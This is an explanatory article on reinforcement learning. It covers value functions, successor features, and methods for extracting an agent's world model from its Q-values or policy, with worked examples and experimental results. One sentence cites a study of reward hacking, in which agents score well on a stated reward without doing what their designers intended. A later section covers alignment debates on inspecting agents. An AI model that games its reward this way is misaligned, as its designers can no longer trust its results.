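# Representing learned knowledge separately from value functions in reinforcement learning

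## What a value function records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number, the reward. Over many steps, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Such agents have learned to play Go, chess and many video games.

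Many reinforcement learning agents compress what they have learned into a value function. For each available action, the value function returns a single number, the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. As long as the reward stays the same, the agent needs only these numbers to choose an action. But they don't record what the agent expects to happen, and they go out of date when the reward changes. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed several ways to store the same knowledge in separate parts so that it can serve more than one purpose.

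### The basic terms, in a world with two halls

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A very small example, the two-hall world, is enough to define the terms.

An agent starts in hall A, goes left or right, collects whatever lies that way and arrives in hall B. There it goes left or right again, collects again, and the episode (one run from start to finish) ends.

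| Hall | Action | Items collected | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 2 coffees | hall B |
| A | right | 1 parcel | hall B |
| B | left | 1 coffee | end |
| B | right | 3 parcels | end |

The halls are the states, and left and right are the actions. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. Nothing here is random, so every probability is 0 or 1. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. This world has four policies, including "always left" and "always right".

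The reward depends on the value someone assigns to each item. Initially, every item is worth 1, so going left in hall A earns a reward of 2.

The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards by the same factor for every step of delay. In the two-hall world γ is 0.5, and an item from hall B counts half as much as an item from hall A. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the effect of γ with a short corridor that has a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at one end. With γ at 0, only the action that steps directly onto the goal has any value. With γ at 1, both directions have equal value from the middle of the corridor, since the agent can always reach the goal eventually. A γ of 0.9 favours the shortest route.

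### The Bellman equation and temporal-difference learning

A value function gives the expected discounted sum of future reward under a given policy. The version that matters most here takes both a state s and an action a, and goes by the letter Q: the agent takes action a now and follows the policy from then on. Q obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the current step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E is the average over anything random. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. When the episode ends, the last term is zero.

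For "always left", the value of going left in hall B is 1, so the value of going left in hall A is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. For "always right", the value in hall B is 3, so the value in hall A is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, the same as for "always left".

An agent can also use Q to find a better policy than the one it has evaluated, by choosing the action with the higher value in each hall. Suppose it has evaluated "always left". In hall A, left is worth 2.5 and right is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the agent keeps left. In hall B, left is worth 1 and right is worth 3, so it switches to right. The new policy, left and then right, is worth 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, the highest value possible in this world. Bellman proved that such a step never makes a policy worse, and a large family of algorithms alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

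So far the arithmetic has relied on the table, which a learning agent does not have. It has only its own experience: it was in one state, took an action, received a reward and landed in another state. Temporal-difference learning turns that experience into values by nudging the stored number towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

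The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The learning rate η sets how much of the gap to close at once. In a world without randomness, η can be 1. With that setting, an agent that starts with zeros everywhere and follows "always left" stores 2 for hall A (the reward of 2 plus half of hall B's initial value of 0) and 1 for hall B on the first run. On the second run, the error in hall A is 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 = 0.5, and the entry rises to 2.5. After that, the errors are zero and learning stops.

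Q-learning, the best-known variant, replaces a′ with the highest-valued next action, so it learns the values of the best policy even while the agent follows a different one, for instance to explore. It converges to the correct values when they are stored in a table of states and actions, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Convergence is no longer certain when a neural network replaces the table.

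### What is missing from 2.5

The reward r is the only outside input to the update. The calculation is the same whether a reward of 2 came from two coffees or two parcels, so the agent discards the distinction as it learns, and no later analysis of Q can recover it.

In the two-hall world, "always left" and "always right" have the same value from hall A. But "always left" yields 2.5 discounted coffees and no parcels, while "always right" yields 2.5 discounted parcels and no coffee, so an owner waiting for a parcel would care which one the agent follows. The values also leave out timing. "Always left" picks up three items and "always right" picks up four, but most of the parcels come late, and discounting makes the totals equal. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes Q as a mixture of the reward function and the order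 in which rewards arrive.

If coffee becomes worthless while parcels are worth the same as before, "always left" is worth 0 and "always right" is still worth 2.5. The stored values remain 2.5 and 2.5, and the agent can't work out the correct ones from those two numbers, so it has to relearn from experience. With η at 1, this takes two more runs of "always left". After the first, the entry for hall A drops to 0.5, because it still contains half of the old value from hall B. After the second, it reaches 0. Relearning takes longer in a building with fifty halls in a row, where a change in the last hall would work its way back by one hall per run, and real tasks are random and far larger.

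In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) say the difficulty arises because each stored value depends on distant parts of the world. A local change, such as a blocked route or a new price in one place, alters the values of every state from which the agent might reach that place. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* makes the same criticism of agents that learn directly from experience without a model: they need many interactions, generalise poorly to new tasks, and must relearn when the dynamics change.

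### Between a value function and a full model

The obvious remedy is to store a model of the environment, which consists of a table of one-step dynamics and a reward function. An agent with a model can simulate a policy such as "always left", count what it would collect, and apply the current rewards. The agent changes one reward if coffee loses its value, or one row of the table if a door closes.

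Carvalho and colleagues observe that an agent with a one-step model can answer almost any question about the future, given enough computing time. However, the number of simulated runs needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with their length. Value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to all states in turn, needs less computation, but the number of operations per sweep still grows with the square of the number of states. The model also has to be accurate, and Murphy warns that the errors of a learned one-step model compound as the agent simulates further ahead, so long simulations become inaccurate.

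Neither extreme, then, suits an agent whose reward changes often and which has little time to compute. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choice with a commuter who buys coffee on the way to the office. One route has length 4 and passes a café with coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. If the commuter is in a hurry and gives distance a weight of −1.5, coffee 1 and food 0, the route's value is −6 + 3 = −3. An ordinary value function stores only the −3. If the agent also stores the 4, 3 and 5, it can recompute the value for new weights without making new trips or having a map of the town. On a morning when the commuter is hungry and food also has a weight of 1, the value is −6 + 3 + 5 = 2.

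This is the idea behind successor features. For each action, the agent stores the expected discounted amount of each chosen feature under a policy, here coffees and parcels, and multiplies these amounts by the current prices only when it has to choose. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) proposed the successor representation, a prediction of how often the agent will visit each state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) generalised it and introduced the term "successor features".

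General value functions apply the same learning methods to predicting any signal. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil et al., 2011) describes a robot architecture built from many such predictions, each with its own policy. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduces options, which are stored behaviours, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. Each option has a start condition, a policy and a stop condition.

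General value functions, successor features and options are compatible, and they overlap. An ordinary value function is a general value function whose signal is the reward. If the signal counts coffees instead, the general value function is one component of the successor features. Options differ in that they store how to act rather than what will follow. They sit between a value function and a model only in a loose sense, as reusable pieces larger than a single action. An agent may also store predictions about its options, but these are separate from the options themselves.

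Predictive representations lie between a one-step model and a value function in a fairly exact sense. A model describes single steps, whereas the successor representation adds up all future steps under a policy, with later ones discounted. AIhub's *the successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) explains that with a discount of 0, only the next step counts, which gives back the one-step model. A larger discount looks further ahead. Multiplying the predictions by a reward and adding them up gives an ordinary value. Russek, Cheong and colleagues, in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, therefore speak of partially computed action values. The agent has already done the slow part of the calculation, predicting the future, but has not yet applied the rewards.

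A change in the environment can make the agent's stored predictions wrong, however, and they are hard to correct. Suppose that going left in hall A now ends the episode at once. The agent still predicts 2.5 coffees when the true figure is 2, and adjusting the prices will not fix the prediction. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) states that successor features carry over to new reward functions but not to new dynamics. The predictions also belong to one policy, so those stored for "always left" do not cover what happens under "always right". Murphy counts this among the main limitations of the successor representation.

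The decomposition is still used outside research on transfer, where it originated. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies agents that score well on a stated reward without doing what its designers intended. It assumes that the reward is linear in features, uses expected discounted features, and relates both to successor features.

### Inspection, transfer and reuse

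People want separate storage for at least three reasons, and it is a mistake to treat them as one.

Inspection means that a person can look at what the agent has stored and learn what it expects. A person can learn this from "2.5 discounted coffees, no parcels" but not from "2.5" alone. The founding papers contain little about inspection. Dayan wanted better generalisation between states, and Barreto, Dabney and colleagues wanted transfer. The nearest support is a remark in the commuting article that an agent could track quantities it is not trying to optimise, such as the food in each café, though the purpose is for the agent to use them later, not for a person to read them.

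Transfer to new rewards means that when the rewards change, the agent can calculate the new values of its stored policies without further experience. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues use a stricter standard based on performance. An agent trained on more tasks must perform at least as well on every task as it would if trained on only some of them. They consider only tasks that share the same dynamics and differ in reward, but this covers more situations than it may seem. For example, the value of food and water to an animal changes with its hunger and thirst, and a factory may have a stable production line but volatile prices.

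Reusing policies means using behaviour learned for one purpose to help with another, if possible in combination with other behaviours. Knowing the old policies' values is not enough for this. If every item is worth 1, an agent that has learned "always left" and "always right" gets 2.5 by following either one throughout. The best policy takes its first move from one and its second from the other, and gets 3.5.

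A method can do well on one of these aims and badly on the next. Suppose the agent stores the sum and difference of coffees and parcels instead of the two separate amounts. "Always left" becomes (2.5, 2.5) and "always right" becomes (2.5, −2.5). Transfer works exactly as before, because any pair of prices for coffees and parcels can be converted into a pair of weights on the sum and difference. But a reader who does not know what the two numbers stand for cannot interpret them, and when a neural network learns its own features, there may be no definition to look up. A single prediction of how many coffees "always left" will bring is easy to read, but it does not help the agent value "always right" once the price of parcels goes up. An option that stores "always left" as a behaviour lets the agent repeat it at any time, under any prices, but does not record what it will bring back.

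## Deciding whether the knowledge must be stored separately

With separate storage, an agent that tracks coffees and parcels keeps two numbers per action instead of one, and somebody has to choose what to track before training starts. Separate storage would be unnecessary if an engineer could work out the missing knowledge from the final values.

A single value is not enough to determine the environment's dynamics, since 2.5 may stand for coffees or for parcels. But a trained agent holds a whole table of values, and the Bellman equation ties each entry to the entries of the states that follow, so the table as a whole might determine the dynamics. A proof from 2020 appears to rule this out, while theorems from 2026 give conditions under which it is possible.

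### Two routes with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to explain an agent's choice by the outcome it was heading for. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* argues that this outcome can't always be recovered from the Q-values after training. The counterexample is a tiny undiscounted world in which the agent makes two moves.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
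| s0 | up | 0 | s1 |
| s0 | down | 0 | s2 |
| s1 | up | 2 | end |
| s1 | down | 1 | end |
| s2 | up | 1 | end |
| s2 | down | 2 | end |

The agent earns 2 by going up twice or by going down twice, so both actions in the start state s0 have a value of 2. Someone who knows only these values can't tell which route the agent will take. Yau and colleagues generalise this example in a theorem. They argue that in any environment with more than one optimal policy, no method that starts after training can reliably identify the intended outcome. Training a second program to predict behaviour from the Q-values of earlier agents doesn't solve the problem, because two agents with identical Q-values may take different routes.

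Such ties also occur in less artificial settings. In Taxi, a standard test environment where a cab picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, Yau and colleagues found a trained agent whose best and second-best actions led to two different, equally good routes. To address this, they have the agent learn a "belief map", a table of the future states it expects to visit, alongside its values.

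However, the proof doesn't fully support the theorem, because it uses only the value of s0. Someone who had the full table of Q-values and knew where each action leads could infer much more about the agent's behavior. Going up from s0 leads to s1, where up is worth 2 and down is worth 1, so the agent would go up again. Only the tie at s0 would remain unresolved. But Q-values don't specify where actions lead, and the table would be the same if up from s0 led to s2 and down led to s1.

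Researchers call it value equivalence when different dynamics produce the same values. It is common in worlds with a single goal. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward of 1 at one spot. The best achievable value of a cell is the discount factor γ raised to the power of the cell's distance from the goal. With γ at 0.9, every cell two steps away has a value of 0.81. The Q-values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of several equally distant cells the move leads to.

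### Solving the Bellman equation for the dynamics

Letcher and colleagues argue that the ambiguity shrinks, and often disappears, when an agent has learned values for several different rewards. Many agents have, including goal-conditioned agents, which take a goal as an extra input and learn a Q-function for each goal. A goal can be any reward function, not only a place to reach.

Their method, P-learning, holds the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the dynamics until the Bellman equation is satisfied, whereas Q-learning adjusts the values to fit a given environment. P-learning requires the Q-values, the agent's policy, the reward function for each goal and the discount factor. It requires no further experience of the environment because it draws its samples from the candidate model.

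The equation becomes simple once the known quantities are grouped together. For each state s′ and goal g, let

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ · V(s′, g)

be the worth of arriving in s′: the reward for arriving, plus the discounted value V of following the policy from there. The Bellman equation then reads

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g)

where the sum runs over all possible next states and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Q and M are known, and the probabilities are the unknowns. Each goal contributes one linear equation, so the goals together form a linear system, M · P(s, a) = Q(s, a), in which M has a row for each goal and a column for each state.

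Suppose an action leads to one of three rooms. Under one goal, arriving in the first, second and third rooms is worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the action is worth 0.5. The action could always lead to the second room, or it could lead to the first and third rooms half the time each. Now add a second goal, under which arriving in the second room is worth 1 and arriving in the others is worth 0. Under this goal, the action is worth 1 if it always leads to the second room and 0 if it never does. The action's values under the two goals determine all three probabilities, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

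In a world with random transitions, the general condition is that M has full rank, meaning that any change in the transition probabilities changes the values under at least one goal. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with at least as many goals as states, almost every choice of reward functions satisfies this condition. The common scheme of one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for arriving there, also works except in rare cases. They construct a three-state world where this scheme fails only when the discount is exactly 1/√2.

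Deterministic worlds need far fewer goals, and a single goal is enough for almost every reward function. Each action has exactly one successor state, so the task is to find the column of M that equals Q(s, a). The answer is unique as long as no two states have the same column.

Having values for a variety of rewards helps determine the dynamics. Values for many policies or many discounts do not generally make up for having only one reward. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues describe worlds whose dynamics remain undetermined even given one reward's values for every policy at every discount. This matters for architectures such as Horde, whose predictions can differ in policy, time scale and the signal they predict. By this result, only different signals can be relied on to determine the dynamics.

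P-learning returns a model even when it has too few goals. If the model is a table, the method keeps its starting guess wherever the values don't determine the dynamics, and a reader could easily mistake that guess for something the agent had learned. The raw solution can also contain negative probabilities, although a modified version of the algorithm prevents this.

### How many goals were enough in practice

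Letcher and colleagues tested the method in three versions of FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells in four connected rooms. They extracted a model from each trained agent, used the model to plan for two goals the agent had never trained on, and compared the resulting policies with the optimal ones. One goal was to reach a target without entering an unsafe cell.

| Version | Effect of a move | Training goals | Result on unseen goals |
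|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | always goes the chosen way | 1 | optimal |
| Windy | goes the chosen way half the time, otherwise turns 90° to either side | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | goes the chosen way, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

The researchers made extraction easier in two of these cases. In the deterministic version, they added random noise to the reward of every cell, which guarantees that no two columns of M are the same. In the windy version, they told the extraction procedure that a move can only end in the current cell or one of its four neighbours. That leaves five unknown probabilities per action, and the theory requires four goals when the possible next cells are known. The teleporting result is surprising because the guarantee would require 68 goals. Most of that world is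 still deterministic, which probably explains part of the gap.

Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, has a continuous range of states, so a finite set of goals cannot include one for every state. For goals that reward the arm for coming close to a target, the theory requires enough goals to cover the whole state space. The researchers used only four fingertip positions. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, yet the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. Some of that accuracy may come from the starting guess, since the model begins by predicting that almost nothing moves, and an arm does not move far in a single step. The starting guess is less likely to explain the planning results. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on three separate goals, which were to reach a distant point, a particular pair of joint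 angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. Successor features based on fingertip position could not have handled the angle and velocity goals, because those rewards are not weighted sums of the position rewards.

The team also trained ten Reacher agents at each of 42 network sizes. The rank correlation between an agent's return (its total discounted reward) and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so agents with higher returns almost always had more accurate models. But every agent faced the same task, and network size may have affected both return and model error, so the correlation does not show that the agents used accurate dynamics to choose their actions.

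Another experiment used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent trained on positions and another on velocities, and the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this to suggest that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the models' shared errors could equally come from the extraction procedure, which was the same for both.

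### Recovering a model from behaviour alone

P-learning requires access to the Q-values. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show that the policy can be enough if the agent is competent at a wide range of goals. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between such sequences.

The procedure offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose an inspector wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The inspector gives the agent a goal with two alternatives: press the button 50 times and have the door open at most 20 times, or press it 50 times and have it open more than 20 times. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative, and a competent agent chooses the more likely one. The inspector then repeats the test with other thresholds. If the agent switches alternatives at around 30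 openings, the probability that a press opens the door is about 0.6.

The error of such an estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. For a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound for 51 steps rises to about 0.14. Long goals therefore matter more than a perfect record. By contrast, an agent that is competent only at immediate outcomes reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it can be optimal without knowing them.

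Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption behind the theorem. Even so, the average error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

The original proof assumes an agent that never acts at random and sees the full state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and nothing can be learned from its choices. The paper also shows that simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents, such as a choice between a run of openings and a run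 of failures. With these bets, the error falls roughly as 1/n, times a logarithm, instead of 1/√n.

The extension to partly hidden worlds is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to hidden states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics.

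Both theorems also assume an agent that accepts goals of this kind. A program trained to maximise one fixed score takes no instructions, so an inspector cannot offer it a bet.

### Where the two results meet

The 2020 counterexample from Yau and colleagues is consistent with the 2026 theorems from Letcher and colleagues, because the small world it uses is one of the exceptions that the later theorem excludes. Letcher and colleagues attach rewards to the state an agent arrives in, so we can have each of the four final moves in the small world lead to its own end state, which gives that move's reward. They also require a discount below 1, say 0.9. Arriving in s1 is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and so is arriving in s2. These two middle states have identical columns. Going up from s0 is also worth 1.8, which matches both, so the condition for a unique answer fails.

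Giving the agent an extra 0.01 for reaching s1 removes the tie. Arriving there is then worth 1.81, so an inspector with exact values can tell that up leads to s1. Going up twice also becomes the only optimal policy, so the 2020 theorem no longer applies.

Learned values are never exact, however. If Δ is the smallest gap between two columns and m is the number of actions, the proof by Letcher and colleagues guarantees the right answer for errors below Δ / (2(1 + γm)). (The printed theorem multiplies by (1 + γm) instead of dividing, which would contradict its statement that recovery can fail once errors reach Δ/2.) With a gap of 0.01, two actions and a discount of 0.9, the values must be accurate to about 0.0018. Adding a second goal that gives a reward of 1 for reaching s1 widens the gap between the middle states to 1 and raises the tolerated error, summed over both goals, to about 0.18. Separating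 the two end states that give a reward of 2 would still require another goal.

"Almost every reward function" refers to rewards drawn at random from a continuous range. People tend to write rewards in round numbers, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which produce ties, so the result is less reassuring in practice. An engineer who wants to extract the dynamics later should train on several distinct goals, or add noise to the reward and accept that the agent then optimises something slightly different.

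### The dynamics and the future behind a value

Even with perfect dynamics, we can answer only part of the question that Yau and colleagues asked. We can combine the dynamics with the policy to simulate what the agent will do, but the simulated future may differ from the one that went into the agent's values. Yau and colleagues list several causes: the environment may be random, it may have changed since training, the learning method may have a systematic bias, or the agent may have learned from old stored experience that no longer represents the world. One of their blackjack agents learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games, overestimated its risk of going over 21, and stopped drawing cards too early. A simulation with the real odds would show the agent stopping, but not the exaggerated risk that made it stop.

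P-learning does better here than a simulation of the real game because it works from the agent's own values. Letcher and colleagues prove that, given enough goals, almost any set of Q-values determines a unique best-fitting model, even midway through training. But P-learning treats every error in the values as an error in the dynamics, which can be misleading.

In the two-hall world, for example, one run after coffee became worthless, the agent following "always left" still had 0.5 stored for hall A, although the entry for hall B was already 0. Suppose an inspector looks for the successor of hall A that best explains the 0.5. If left leads to hall B or to the end, the value should be 0. If it leads back to hall A, the value should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is closer. The best-fitting model therefore has left leading from hall A back to itself, although the 0.5 is just an outdated value.

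The theorem of Richens and colleagues has a similar limit. It shows that the policy encodes the true dynamics, which can be recovered within the error bound, but it does not show that the agent uses them to plan. Recovering the agent's own model, which may be wrong, requires assuming that the agent has such a model and acts almost optimally according to it.

### Building in a labelled model

An alternative is to give the agent a separate, explicit model of the dynamics. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have argued about whether this makes an agent easier to understand and control.

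Richens and colleagues argue for an explicit model. If a generally capable agent has to learn the dynamics anyway, leaving the model implicit doesn't avoid that work, and an explicit model is easier to inspect and to use for checking plans in advance. They also note that the model limits how well an agent that plans with it can perform. For agents without an explicit model, they suggest extracting one from the policy, so that safety proposals that depend on an accurate model could still use it. So far, they have demonstrated extraction only in a world of 20 states.

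A label shows where the model is but does not guarantee that its contents are accurate or readable. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and Atari games, has a component its designers call the model. Letcher and colleagues class MuZero among algorithms that learn value-equivalent models, which must produce the right values but may get the dynamics wrong. Someone inspecting that component could face the same ambiguity as in the table of Q-values. Some behaviour may also bypass the model, much as a person shivers without reasoning about the weather.

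Leaving out the model does not make an agent less goal-directed either. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a blog post for AI safety researchers, suggests that agents with a model pursue goals while agents without one act from habit. Its borrowed example is two noughts-and-crosses players, one that searches through possible moves and one that looks its moves up in a table. They play identically, but only the first seems to have a goal. A reply to the post objects that powerful agents without a model usually seem goal-directed too, and names OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Even a robot that gets out of mazes by always following the right-hand wall looks somewhat goal-directed, though it has no obvious model. On this view, the value of a labelled model depends on how much it helps the people who inspect it.

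### When separate storage is worth the cost

The extra memory needed depends on what the agent stores. Storing two features doubles the number of values, but a full table of expected visits requires far more. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so an ordinary Q-table has 3,000 entries. A table of expected visits from each state-action pair to every state-action pair has nine million.

Extracting the dynamics from learned values takes less work than storing the dynamics separately when people need nothing else, the agent has learned accurate values for many different rewards, and there is time to plan with the extracted model whenever the reward changes. In Reacher, extraction took less than ten seconds after a training run of under five minutes. The method has not yet been shown to work in very large environments.

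Separate storage is worthwhile when the agent trains on one reward or a few similar ones, because its values may then be consistent with many different environments. It is also worthwhile when the reward changes too quickly to plan again from scratch, provided the new rewards are combinations of the stored features. It is the only dependable choice when someone will later need to know what the agent expected at the time it acted. The engineer has to make that decision before training. A finished agent can still learn to predict the results of its policy from new experience, but those predictions will describe what the policy does now, and the expectations that shaped the original values will be lost.

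## Choosing features and learning successor features

An agent that predicts how much of each feature it will encounter, instead of predicting rewards, first needs a set of features. It can then learn the predictions with a small change to temporal-difference learning. Choosing the features is harder, particularly when the agent sees only images and has to find its own. In that case, the learning rule can drive every feature to the same constant.

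### Separating the amounts from the prices

Successor features depend on one assumption: the reward for a step is a weighted sum of measured features of that step.

r = φ · w

In the two-hall world, φ is the pair (coffees, parcels) and w is the pair of prices. Going left in hall A gives φ = (2, 0), so when w = (1, 1) the reward is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2.

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be the features of successive steps, starting with action a in state s. Putting the assumption into the definition of Q gives

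Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + … ]

= E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ] · w

= ψ(s, a) · w

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the average. The average that remains is the list of successor features, written ψ.

Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward satisfies this assumption if the reward itself is one of the features. That doesn't help much in practice, because if the reward is the only feature, ψ is the ordinary value function. The separation is useful only when someone fixes the features first and many later rewards turn out to be weighted sums of them.

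### Learning the amounts

Successor features obey a Bellman equation of their own, with the features in the place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ + γ · ψ(s′, a′) ]

Any method that can learn Q can therefore learn ψ. The temporal-difference version, with a second update that learns the prices, looks like this:

```
set every ψ(s, a) to zero and w to any starting guess
for each run:
    s ← starting state
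    repeat until the run ends:
        take an action a
        observe the features φ, the reward r and the next state s′
        if the run has ended:
            target ← φ
        otherwise:
            a′ ← the action the policy picks in s′
            target ← φ + γ · ψ(s′, a′)
        ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + η · [ target − ψ(s, a) ]
        w ← w + α · [ r − φ · w ] · φ
        s ← s′
```

With η at 1, an agent that follows "always left" stores (2, 0) for hall A and (1, 0) for hall B on the first run. On the second run, the entry for hall A becomes (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0), the correct value. Learning ψ takes two runs, the same number as learning Q.

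The agent also needs entries for the actions its policy avoids. Suppose it tries going right in hall A once. The target is (0, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 1), because the update looks up the policy's next action, left, whatever the agent actually does next. For the same reason, one set of runs can train the entries for several policies at once. The full table for the two-hall world is:

| Hall | Action now | ψ if "always left" follows | ψ if "always right" follows |
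|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | (2.5, 0) | (2, 1.5) |
| A | right | (0.5, 1) | (0, 2.5) |
| B | left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | right | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

At prices of (1, 1), the "always left" column gives hall A the earlier values of 2.5 for left and 1.5 for right. If coffee becomes worthless, the prices change to (0, 1), but the agent's entries stay the same. The "always left" column then gives 0 for left and 1 for right, and the "always right" column gives 1.5 and 2.5.

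If the agent isn't told the new reward weights, it has to infer them from the rewards it receives by updating w. On its first trip left from hall A after the change, it expects a reward of 2 and gets 0. With α at 0.25, coffee's weight falls by 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1, from 1 to 0. That one step corrects every value in both halls, and it would correct every value even if the building had fifty halls.

### One feature per state

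Dayan's successor representation is the case where every state has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. The entries of ψ are then discounted counts of visits. From hall A they are (1, 0.5), since the agent is in hall A now and will be in hall B one step later. Each weight is the reward for the corresponding state.

In the two-hall world these counts are too coarse. "Always left" and "always right" both visit the halls in the amounts (1, 0.5), but they collect different things there. Using one feature for each state-action pair separates them. In the order A-left, A-right, B-left, B-right, the counts are (1, 0, 0.5, 0) for "always left" and (0, 1, 0, 0.5) for "always right". Weighting these counts by the rewards of the four moves, (2, 1, 1, 3), again gives both policies a value of 2.5.

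The designer doesn't have to choose any features here, and the four counts can express any reward for the four moves, including rewards that have nothing to do with coffee or parcels. But the agent has to learn four weights instead of two. When coffee loses its value, going left once in hall A corrects only the weight for A-left, and the agent must also go left in hall B to learn that coffee is worthless there. In a large building, it would have to revisit every coffee machine. Shared features such as "coffees" let the agent apply what it learns about coffee's value in one place to other places. Barreto and colleagues add that if only a few transitions can ever carry a reward, the agent needs features only for those.

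### Rewards outside the list

A small set of features cannot represent every reward. Suppose the owner of the two-hall agent sets the reward to 1 for any step that brings in at least two parcels and 0 otherwise. Going right in hall B yields three parcels and should earn 1, while going right in hall A yields one parcel and should earn 0. No single weight per parcel gives both rewards. The least-squares fit is 0.3, which predicts rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. The agent would then value "always right" at 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, although the true value is 0.5. Adding a third feature, "two or more parcels at once", would fix this, but the agent would have to learn the successor features for it from new experience.

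The reward for every future task has to be a weighted sum of the chosen features, a requirement that *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls "the curse of φ" and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) treats as the method's central limitation. Features commonly come from four sources, which differ in how easily people can interpret them and in which rewards they cover.

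| Source of the features | Can a person read them? | Which rewards do they cover? |
|---|---|---|
| A designer writes them | Yes, each has a definition | Weighted sums of what the designer thought of |
| A network fits past rewards | Rarely | Rewards that resemble the past ones |
| A network learns to redraw images | Rarely | Rewards tied to things that stand out in the image |
| A method separates independent factors, such as position and colour | Usually, once someone has named the factors | Goals stated factor by factor |

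### Hand-made features against learned ones

Barreto and colleagues compared hand-made features with features learned from past rewards. Their agent moved through four rooms containing 12 objects of three classes, and picked up an object by passing over it. It had to collect the good objects, avoid the bad ones and reach a goal region. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers began a new task by drawing a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class. Reaching the goal always earned 1. The sequence had 250 tasks, and they repeated it 30 times.

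The hand-made version used four yes-or-no features. Three recorded whether the agent touched an object of a given class, and the fourth recorded whether it reached the goal. These features reproduce every possible reward exactly. For the learned version, an ordinary Q-learning agent first gathered data on 20 tasks. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict the rewards of all 20 tasks from one shared hidden layer, and used that layer as φ. Because all the predictions relied on the same layer, it had to capture what the 20 reward functions have in common.

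Both versions earned more than twice the average return of the better of two rival methods. Surprisingly, the agent seemed to reach good performance faster with the learned features than with the exact, hand-made ones. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the hand-made features are zero almost everywhere, while the learned ones are non-zero over most of the space and so give the agent something to learn from at every step.

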